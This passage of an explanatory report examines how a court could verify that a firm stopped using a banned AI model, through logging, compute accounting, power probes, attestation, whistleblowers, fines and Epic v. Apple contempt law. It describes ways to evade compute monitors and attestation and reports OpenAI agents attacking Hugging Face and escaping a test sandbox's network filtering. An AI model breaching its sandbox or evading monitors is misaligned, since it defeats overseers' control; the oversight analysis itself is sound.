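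A log can serve as evidence of which model answered a question. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes logging each request and answer with the exact model version and random seed, then rerunning a random sample on a trusted copy of the model. The method is mainly meant to detect stolen weights leaving a company, but it would also help here. If Calder answered a customer with its old model but logged the replacement as the model used, rerunning the request on the replacement would usually produce text that differed from the logged answer.

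As with product testing, the number of checks needed depends on the share of records that are false and hardly at all on the total number of records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) gives an example in which 3,200 checks have a 96 percent chance of exposing a firm that falsifies one record in a thousand. But sampling can't find a job that left no receipt, so the verifier also needs the subtraction in step four.

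That step is the hardest, because nobody can simply read off how much work a chip has done. Baker and colleagues note that a chip may do anywhere from under 1 percent to around 90 percent of its theoretical maximum, depending on the job and how well engineers have tuned it. One of their methods estimates

chip-hours explained = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilization)

Suppose Calder trains its replacement model, which takes 5.9 × 10²³ operations, on chips with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second. At 40 percent utilization, the job accounts for about 408,000 chip-hours. If Calder's engineers secretly reached 50 percent, the job took only 327,000, leaving about 82,000 chip-hours for something else. The verifier can guard against this by assuming 50 percent, but then an honest firm that manages only 40 percent appears to be hiding 82,000 chip-hours. Baker and colleagues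 suggest helping such firms become more efficient, which would reduce false alarms but require a good deal of cooperation.

### What fits inside a 3 percent gap

Suppose better measurements bring the unexplained share down to 3 percent. Calder's 1,000 chips provide 720,000 chip-hours in a 30-day month, and its receipts account for 698,400. The remaining 21,600 would be enough to run 30 chips nonstop all month. The gap may have an innocent explanation, since chips break down and sit idle between jobs.

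The table shows what Calder could do with 30 chips. It assumes that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training, as before, and a quarter of that when answering questions, which usually uses a chip less efficiently. Answering takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a third as many as training.

| Hidden activity | What 30 chips could do |
|---|---|
| Answer questions with the old 70-billion-parameter model | About 3.7 million answers of 500 tokens a day |
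| Answer questions with a distilled 7-billion-parameter model | About 37 million such answers a day |
| Fine-tune the old model on 100 million tokens | Finish in about an hour |
| Train a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on 140 billion tokens | Finish in under six days |
| Train a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch on 1.4 trillion tokens | Finish in about 19 months |

A 3 percent gap is therefore too small to secretly train another model the size of Calder's within a year, but large enough to run a substantial business on the old one. Baker and colleagues aim their methods at projects that use thousands of chips for months, and accept that smaller uses will escape detection. That priority makes sense for an agreement about training new models, but it is poorly suited to an order to stop using an existing one, because Calder did the compute-intensive training before the order.

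Surprise inspections could help find a hidden copy. If the copy stays on the same 30 chips, and inspecting a chip always reveals which model it is running, checking about 95 of the 1,000 chips at random gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of those 30. If the copy runs on only two chips, inspectors would have to check about 780 for the same chance.

### Reading the power supply

Chips report their own power draw and temperature, but the firm's software reads these figures, so the firm could fake them or replay old ones. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200, a data-center chip. From five-second recordings, they could tell with 97 percent accuracy whether the chip was training a model, running one, or doing something unrelated to AI.

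*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used the same kind of probe but compared the chip's current only with recordings of its permitted work. The check detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared question-answering, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 1,000 chips would produce more than 110 an hour, though one alarm is too few for a reliable estimate.

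The check also depends on clean recordings of the permitted work. Kimpson found that adding 90 seconds of training to the roughly 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm threshold made the monitor miss one kind of hidden training completely. The monitor still raised no alarm on permitted work, so an inspector would have had no warning of the failure.

Measuring a whole building requires fewer probes. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested a method on simulated data-center power. It detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a 1 percent false alarm rate. The best disguise hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but a full day of monitoring caught at least 87 percent of the disguised runs. In small-scale training, the disguise required 93 to 267 percent more computing to reach the same result.

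All three studies looked for training, so their results are encouraging for anyone enforcing a limit on it. But a hidden copy that answers questions looks much like a lawful model doing the same. If Calder's replacement model has the same size and design as the old one, the power draw will presumably be almost the same whichever one is running.

### Attestation and approved models

Attestation is a statement, signed by a chip, that identifies the software or model the chip is running. The manufacturer installs a secret key in the chip. When the chip loads a program, it computes a hash of the program and signs the hash with the key. A verifier uses the matching public key to confirm that the signature came from that chip. If the program also hashes the weights it loads, the verifier can compare the result with the hash of a model the court has approved.

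A cloud provider could make this comparison before allowing a model to run. A list of approved models would work better than a list of banned ones, because changing a single weight in Calder's old model gives it a new hash that wouldn't be on the banned list. But every lawful update would also need approval, and someone would have to confirm that the update wasn't derived from the old model.

Calder might still load the approved file as a decoy and then read the old weights from an encrypted file that the provider can't recognize. Preventing this would require attestation of all the code and data on the machine, and Baker and colleagues list disguised weights as an unsolved problem. The hardware has weaknesses too. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in security technologies of this kind from Intel and AMD.

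Even perfect attestation covers only the chips that the verifier knows about. Calder could rent undeclared chips from another provider through a subsidiary, or compress the old model to 35 gigabytes and run it on two gaming cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each. The cloud provider's comparison wouldn't catch this either, because Calder never has to submit the old model to it. *Beyond Training* (2026), which reviewed the controls offered by four large AI vendors, acknowledges that market-led schemes and self-regulation can't reach models that firms host themselves.

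Cankaya and colleagues propose to monitor a data center's network connections instead. Devices on every cable would hash all the traffic entering and leaving, and the firm would later have to explain a random sample of it. This would make it difficult to send a hidden model's answers to customers. It would not stop staff from using the model inside the building, and the proposal does not cover undeclared hardware.

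Verifiers could look for hidden hardware by tracking chips from the factory to the scrapyard, inspecting suspicious sites and studying satellite images. They might find thousands of chips in a warehouse this way, but they won't find two gaming cards in a spare room. Shavit leaves consumer hardware out of his scheme because policing it would mean watching what individuals do on their own computers, which he considers unacceptable. Hundreds of thousands of data-center chips were also in use by 2023, many without the security features his scheme needs.

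The table separates what someone could use now from what is still a proposal or an experiment.

| Method | Status | Main gap for a hidden copy |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation of the software on a chip | On sale, with known security flaws | Covers only declared chips |
| Signed certificates for particular models and answers | A limited open-source version existed by 2025 | The firm can leave out the incriminating ones |
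| Certificates that a firm can't withhold | Proposal | Covers only declared chips |
| Probes on a chip's power supply | Tested on single chips | Tested for hidden training, not for which model is running |
| A power meter for a whole data center | Tested in simulation | Same as for probes |
| Hashes of all data-center traffic | Design for a device | Misses use inside the building |
| Tamper-proof enclosures that sign claims about a chip's work | Proposal | Older chips don't have them |
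| Tracking of all AI chips from factory to scrap | Proposal | Leaves out consumer hardware |

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) proposed the enclosures in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. A second processor inside the enclosure would check what the chip was doing and could block forbidden work. An attempt to open the enclosure would erase the secret key, so the chip could no longer sign anything. This would deal with a hidden chip better than attestation alone, because a chip that won't run unapproved models is harmless wherever it is. But Petrie and colleagues say that several technical problems remain and that early versions may have to compromise on security.

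### OpenAI's two pauses

In 2026 OpenAI twice announced that it had stopped training some of its models. No court had ordered it to stop, so it had no duty to prove anything, but the pauses are a useful test of how much an outsider could have confirmed.

On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models the company meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold, while smaller training runs and tests continued. The company gave two reasons: its AI agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and early evidence suggested that an upcoming model might have dangerous hacking abilities.

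The second pause followed an incident on September 20, when an agent in a restricted test environment found a gap in the network filtering and reached a public chatbot. According to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its newest models, along with any internal use that let them operate software tools. ChatGPT and the public API kept running. The company said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026).

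Even the dates were hard to establish from outside. OpenAI's August statement didn't say when the two weeks began or ended. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026), published the same day, described the company as pausing its training, while Condon dates the first halt to July. Condon writes that OpenAI decided on the second pause hours after a disclosure on September 25. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says this pause ran from September 20 to October 1. If so, it was nearly half over before the public heard of it.

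Anyone with an account could confirm that ChatGPT was still working, but the pause didn't cover it. To confirm that the training had stopped, an outsider would have needed access to OpenAI's data centers or job records. Power readings wouldn't have been enough in August, because some training was allowed to continue and the readings don't show which model is being trained. The condition for resuming in September was the company's own confidence, which outsiders couldn't measure. None of this suggests that OpenAI's statements were false, and the company had disclosed embarrassing incidents.

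OpenAI could have made the pauses easier to check with little effort. On the first day, it could have given an outside examiner a list of the paused runs and a hash of each one's latest checkpoint. When a run resumed, the examiner could have confirmed that it started from the same checkpoint. This would have ruled out progress on that run during the pause, if the examiner saw the resumed run start. It wouldn't have ruled out a parallel run from a copy of the checkpoint. Only compute accounting or an informant could have exposed such a run. The check also wouldn't have helped with the run behind the September incident, because OpenAI said it would not restart that run.

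### What staff and suppliers know

People may be the best source of evidence about a hidden copy, and the only practical one if the copy is on a drive in a drawer. Baker and colleagues treat whistleblowers and staff interviews as forms of verification, partly because they need no new technology. OpenAI credited 287 people with contributing to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind credited 1,254 for its Gemini models. A company that secretly continued a project of that size would need many people to keep quiet.

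Suppose each person who knows of a violation has a 5 percent chance of reporting it within a year, independently of the others. If 100 people know, the chance of at least one report is over 99 percent. If only three know, the chance is about 14 percent. Training a large model in secret is more like the case with 100 people, while running Calder's old model for a few private customers is more like the case with three. AI now writes much of the code at leading developers, so a secret project may need fewer people than it once did.

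A firm may try to identify and punish whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues suggest having many employees regularly visit an office that the verifier controls, all for the same length of time, so that a whistleblower's visit looks like any other. During these visits, employees could also read the firm's declarations about their own work and point out errors. An engineer who has never heard of a hidden copy may still notice that a job listed as routine testing used far more chips than it should have.

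Accusations can be false, especially if there is a reward, so Baker and colleagues would pay only for those that someone can confirm independently. Precise tips are much easier to confirm. If a former employee names the server and the account, an examiner can check them directly, but if the tip is only "they kept a copy", the examiner has to search the whole company.

Suppliers' records can confirm a tip or prompt an investigation. Chip sellers know how many chips they shipped, and cloud providers, like the supplier of a banned model, keep invoices and usage logs. If Calder declares 1,000 chips and its suppliers delivered 1,040, it has to account for the other 40. Calder could buy through a shell company, but setting up that company and paying its bills would create more records and more potential witnesses. An engineer who takes a copy home on a drive and tells no one would leave no such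 records or witnesses.

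## How should inspections and penalties work when no test is certain?

An uncertain test can still deter a firm from breaking an order if the penalty is large enough to offset the firm's chance of escaping detection. Repeating the test catches more violations, but it also flags more firms that complied, and it helps much less when the tests tend to miss the same violations. A court must also have the power to impose the penalty. In the United States, that power may soon depend on *Epic v. Apple*, a Supreme Court case about companies that follow an order's wording but defeat its purpose.

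### Five tests and a fine

Suppose Calder can make $50 million by secretly continuing to run its old model, and an inspector has a test that catches this 30 percent of the time. The inspector runs five independent tests and treats a single failure as a violation. The chance that all five miss is 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent, so the chance of catching Calder is 83 percent. If Calder weighs only its expected profit, a fine *F* will deter it when

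0.83 × *F* > $50 million

The fine must therefore exceed about $60 million. With a single test, it would have to exceed $167 million.

These figures assume that Calder keeps the $50 million even if the inspector catches it. If the court also takes away the profit, a fine of just over $10 million is enough. A court that can't impose huge fines should therefore try hard to work out what the violation earned.

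Suppose that each test wrongly flags 5 percent of compliant firms. Five independent tests will then flag 23 percent of them (1 − 0.95⁵). If the court fines every flagged firm, Calder risks a fine even if it obeys, so obeying becomes less attractive. The fine then has to exceed $50 million divided by the difference between the rates at which violating and compliant firms are flagged (60.6 percentage points before rounding), which is about $83 million. With a fine that size, a compliant firm would lose an average of $19 million to wrongful fines.

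A flag is also weak evidence of guilt if most firms comply. Suppose 100 of 1,000 firms are cheating. If the inspector flags every firm that fails at least one of the five tests, the flagged firms include 83 cheaters and 204 of the 900 honest firms, so only 29 percent are guilty. If the inspector requires two failures, the flagged firms include 47 cheaters and 20 honest firms, so 70 percent are guilty. But the fine would have to rise to about $111 million, because more cheaters would escape. It would be better to investigate every firm that fails at least one test, and to fine a firm only if a neutral examiner confirms the violation.

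### When the tests share a blind spot

Assuming that the tests' errors are independent is optimistic. If Calder runs its old model only for one private customer, five sets of questions put to the public product will all miss it. The table shows how much independence matters. In every row, a single test catches 30 percent of violators and flags 5 percent of compliant firms.

| Errors of the five tests | Violators caught | Compliant firms flagged | Fine needed if the court fines every flagged firm |
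|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 83% | 23% | $83 million |
| Partly shared | 49% | 10% | $126 million |
| Identical | 30% | 5% | $200 million |

The middle row assumes that half of the violators hide the model where no test can find it, and that each test has a 60 percent chance of catching each of the others. It also assumes that one in ten compliant firms has an unusual but lawful model, which each test flags half the time.

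Correlation between tests spares some honest firms, but it also means that further tests of the same kind catch very few additional violators. In the middle row, a sixth such test would raise the share of violators caught by only 0.3 percentage points. If the inspector instead checked cloud suppliers' invoices, and this caught 30 percent of violators regardless of where they hid the model, the share caught would rise from 49 to 65 percent. An inspector with a limited budget should therefore add a different kind of evidence before adding more tests of the same kind.

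### When the firm reacts to the audit

*Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) models a game between a firm that must unlearn some of its data and an auditor who checks the result. The firm chooses how much to cheat, whereas so far it has only chosen whether to cheat.

The firm picks a value of ε, the measure from certified unlearning, and a higher value leaves more of the data's influence in place. Thorough unlearning makes the model less accurate, which costs the firm

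*G*η² / ε

where η is the share of the training data that it must delete and *G* depends on the model. Doubling the amount of data to delete quadruples the cost, while doubling ε halves it.

The auditor runs *m* independent tests, each costing *c*, and one failed test is enough to declare the firm noncompliant. If false alarms are negligible, the chance of this is

1 − exp(−*m*ε)

For example, when ε is 0.357, each test has a 30 percent chance of catching the firm, and five tests together have an 83 percent chance, as in Calder's case. A firm that fails pays a fine *p* and has to unlearn the data again to a required standard. The firm therefore balances accuracy against the risk of failing. More tests and higher fines both make it unlearn more thoroughly, but with diminishing returns. In the simulations, raising the fine beyond about twice the cost of one test had little further effect.

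### Why more deletion requests can mean fewer inspections

One would expect an auditor to inspect more as people ask for more deletions. Lin and colleagues found that the opposite can be better for the auditor. When the firm has more data to remove, thorough unlearning costs it more accuracy, so it does a sloppier job, which is easier to detect. If the firm doesn't know how many tests to expect, the auditor's best number is

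*m* = ln(*p*ε / *c*) / ε

Suppose a fine is worth 20 times the cost of a test. If ε is 0.136, the best average number of tests is about 7.4, which catches the firm 63 percent of the time. If the firm becomes careless and ε rises to 1, the best number falls to three, which catches it 95 percent of the time.

When fines and deletion volumes are both high, the auditor runs fewer tests as deletion requests increase. In a simulation with a high fine, the auditor began to cut back on tests once the firm had to delete more than 4.5 percent of its training data. When fines are low or requests are few, the number of tests should rise as requests increase.

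The result is a weak argument for cutting inspections, because the formula maximizes fine revenue minus the cost of testing. The auditor collects more fines with fewer tests, but the data's influence stays in more of the models. A regulator that cares mainly about deletion would want to prevent the sloppy work. Lin and colleagues point out that China's 2025 rules call for less frequent audits, as their model predicts for a country with steep fines and many requests, but that policy could have many other explanations.

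### Announced and secret audits

In a second version of the game, the auditor announces the number of tests before the firm decides how thoroughly to unlearn. The auditor always does better this way, because the announced number can influence the firm's choice. An auditor who cares mostly about money can commit to fewer tests, save money and accept weaker unlearning. One who cares mostly about compliance can commit to more tests than the firm would otherwise have expected.

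In the simulations, announcing the number improved the auditor's payoff by up to 563 percent and the firm's by up to 41 percent. The auditor's payoff combines money with a value placed on compliance, so the 563 percent gain doesn't mean that firms unlearned several times more effectively.

The argument applies only to the number of tests. A court could tell Calder to expect five inspections a year without revealing the dates, servers or questions. If Calder knew these details, it could move the old model for the day or block those questions, making the tests much less effective.

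Lin and colleagues make several assumptions that favor the auditor. They treat the tests as independent, though they acknowledge that real tests of the same model may make correlated errors. They assume that each test is as powerful as the mathematics allows, whereas many real unlearning tests pass nearly every false claim. They also assume that the auditor knows how much accuracy the firm would lose by complying. Their experiments used a digit classifier with 7,850 parameters, so the specific numbers don't carry over to a model like Calder's.

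Treating one failure as noncompliance would also penalize many honest firms. The required standard in the simulations was an ε of 0.1. By the formula above, a firm that met this standard exactly would still fail at least one of five tests 39 percent of the time. A usable rule would need a pass mark that allows for such failures.

A fine deters only if someone imposes it. Lin and colleagues cite a finding that 1.3 percent of cases before EU data protection authorities from 2018 to 2023 ended in a fine. Caps on penalties can also weaken deterrence. In the Grok case, the Dutch court set a maximum of €10 million, so a firm that gained $50 million from a violation would keep most of that money even after paying the full penalty.

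### Microsoft's technical committee

The inspector's position affects how much any of these tests can find. The best-known precedent for a long-term software monitor is the technical committee in the antitrust case *United States v. Microsoft*. The 2002 final judgment required Microsoft, among other things, to license the protocols that let rivals' servers work with Windows. Three experts monitored compliance. The government plaintiffs chose one, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. Microsoft paid for the committee and gave it an office on its campus. The experts could interview staff and read source code, but had to keep what they learned confidential.

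The committee's engineers tested the protocol documentation partly by trying to build working software from it. This was a good test because documentation can look complete and still be unusable. They found problems serious enough that Microsoft began rewriting much of the documentation in 2006. The judgment was due to expire in November 2007, but the court extended it until May 2011. A single inspection at the start would have missed most of these problems.

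The judgment also barred anyone from using the committee's findings as evidence in an enforcement proceeding, and it barred committee members from testifying. These limits may have made Microsoft's staff more willing to talk, but they meant the government needed its own evidence to prove a violation. If a monitor working at Calder on those terms found the old model running, the monitor could tell the regulator where to look, but the regulator would still have to obtain the logs itself.

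### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. According to Perez, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

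These evaluators assess the risks of AI models and do not enforce court orders, but someone who regularly sees a company's internal systems would be well placed to notice a model that the company should have deleted. Anthropic compared its evaluators to examiners who work inside a bank, but bank examiners have legal powers, while METR's staff are there at Anthropic's invitation. Perez proposes giving independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence needed to decide whether to stop a system. Such a right would matter most during a dispute, when a company has the strongest reason to restrict access.

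The table compares the main candidates. Its entries for monitors, regulators and neutral examiners describe common arrangements, which a particular order or law could change.

| Inspector | Access | Independence | Secrecy | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court's monitor | Whatever the order grants, sometimes including code and staff | Answers to the court, though the company often pays | The court can seal reports | Usually only with the court's permission |
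| Regulator's staff | Legal powers to demand records and, in the EU, to evaluate models | Independent of the company, but may lack technical expertise | The law protects trade secrets | The agency decides, within legal limits |
| Neutral examiner | The devices and files listed in the protocol | The court appoints the examiner, or both sides agree on one | Reports findings without disclosing secrets | Usually none |
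| Embedded evaluator | Similar to an employee's at Anthropic, within an agreed scope at OpenAI | Depends on the company's continued cooperation | The company can redact some material | Yes, subject to redactions and, at OpenAI, requests for delay |

A neutral examiner suits a question that can be settled once, such as whether Calder's servers still hold the old model. A monitor is better for a ban that lasts years, because Calder could start using the model again after an examiner leaves. The right to publish matters most to people outside the case. For example, the public learned of the expert's findings about Uber's self-driving software only because Uber disclosed them to its investors.

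### How Apple complied on paper

An inspector usually can't punish anyone, even with excellent evidence. In the United States, a court has to find the firm in contempt, which is harder if the firm followed the order's wording. The leading current example is *Epic v. Apple*, in which Apple allowed links to outside payment methods but charged a commission on the purchases.

The Ninth Circuit's opinion, reprinted in Apple's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), describes how Apple planned this. In 2023 Apple considered one proposal with no commission but tight restrictions on the links' appearance and placement, and another that lifted most of those restrictions but charged 27 percent. It combined the 27 percent commission with the tight restrictions. Its usual commission on in-app purchases was 30 percent, and it knew that handling payments elsewhere would cost developers more than the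 3 points they saved. The trial judge found no evidence that any developer had accepted the offer.

Apple also designed a warning screen for users who followed a link, and its staff discussed how to make the screen "scarier". Apple then said in a court filing that it had complied.

Much of the evidence of Apple's intentions came from internal documents that the judge ordered it to hand over, many of which Apple had at first claimed were privileged. They indicated that Apple had picked the commission rate in July 2023, although it justified the rate with a consultant's report dated January 2024. Apple's reasons were not clear from its published rules. If a regulator suspects that Calder has lightly altered its old model and renamed it, Calder's planning documents may be as useful as a lineage test.

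### Letter, spirit and fair notice

The Ninth Circuit relied partly on the injunction's text. It noted that "prohibit" can mean to "severely hinder", and held that a commission high enough to deter every developer was a prohibition in that sense. It also held that two of Apple's restrictions violated the injunction's literal terms. For example, the injunction protected "buttons", and Apple had allowed only buttons that were invisible against the page.

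But the court acknowledged that the text "does not address commissions at all", so it also relied on the injunction's spirit. It reasoned that if only the wording counted, a company could invent a new evasion each time a judge closed off the last one. A company can defend itself by showing that it acted in good faith on a reasonable reading of the order, but the court found that Apple's reading was unreasonable and that it had acted in bad faith.

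Besides its argument about fair notice, Apple says contempt carries a stigma, so punishing a company for conduct the order didn't mention is very different from changing the order to cover that conduct in future. This is a serious argument in AI cases, where an honest firm might not know whether an order covers a distilled model. Under Apple's approach, though, a firm could profit from each loophole until the court closed it. In Apple's case, the contempt ruling came more than 15 months after the injunction took effect in January 2024.

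The legal rule also affects how large a fine has to be. Suppose inspectors catch 83 percent of violations, but courts decline to punish half of those because the order didn't clearly cover them. The chance of a fine falls to about 42 percent, and the fine needed to deter a $50 million gain doubles to about $120 million.

### What civil contempt can impose

The Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding but reversed part of the penalty. The trial judge had permanently banned Apple from charging any commission on linked purchases. A civil contempt sanction can compensate the injured party or pressure the offender to comply, but if it is meant to pressure, the offender must be able to end it by complying. The appeals court thought the permanent ban was closer to a criminal punishment. It suggested the judge could instead ban commissions until Apple proposed a reasonable one and the trial court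 approved it, perhaps with the help of a technical committee.

This limits how a judge could use the earlier arithmetic. Under civil contempt, a judge could charge Calder $1 million a day until it surrendered the old model. If Calder had already stopped using the model, a fixed $60 million fine would punish past conduct unless it compensated someone for a loss. A punitive fine would generally require criminal contempt, with proof beyond a reasonable doubt and, for a fine that large, a jury. A regulator that wants fines big enough to deter hidden violations would do better with a statute that authorizes civil penalties.

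### The Supreme Court's question

On June 30, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court agreed to decide whether violating an injunction's "spirit" is enough for civil contempt, or whether the order must "clearly and unambiguously" forbid the precise conduct. Epic denies that the appeals courts are split on this, according to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Supreme Court Will Consider Challenge to Contempt Order*.

The federal government filed a brief supporting neither side, but it rejected the "spirit" standard, as Apple does, according to AppleInsider's *Amicus briefs show strong support of Apple's Epic arguments* (2026). *32 States and D.C. Back Epic in Apple's Supreme Court Appeal* (Levytam, 2026) reports that 32 states and the District of Columbia urged the Court to uphold the contempt ruling, as did companies including Spotify and Microsoft.

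The case was still undecided in early December 2026. The U.S. Supreme Court docket, *Apple Inc., Petitioner v. Epic Games, Inc* (2026), lists oral argument for January 11, 2027, and shows that Justice Elena Kagan refused in August to halt the trial court's proceedings in the meantime.

A win for Apple would probably undo the contempt finding about commissions. The finding about invisible buttons could survive, because the injunction named buttons. An order that expressly covered any model trained on the old model's outputs would similarly be enforceable under either rule. A general phrase such as "substantially like", the test the court applied to Hytera's radios, might not be specific enough if Apple wins.
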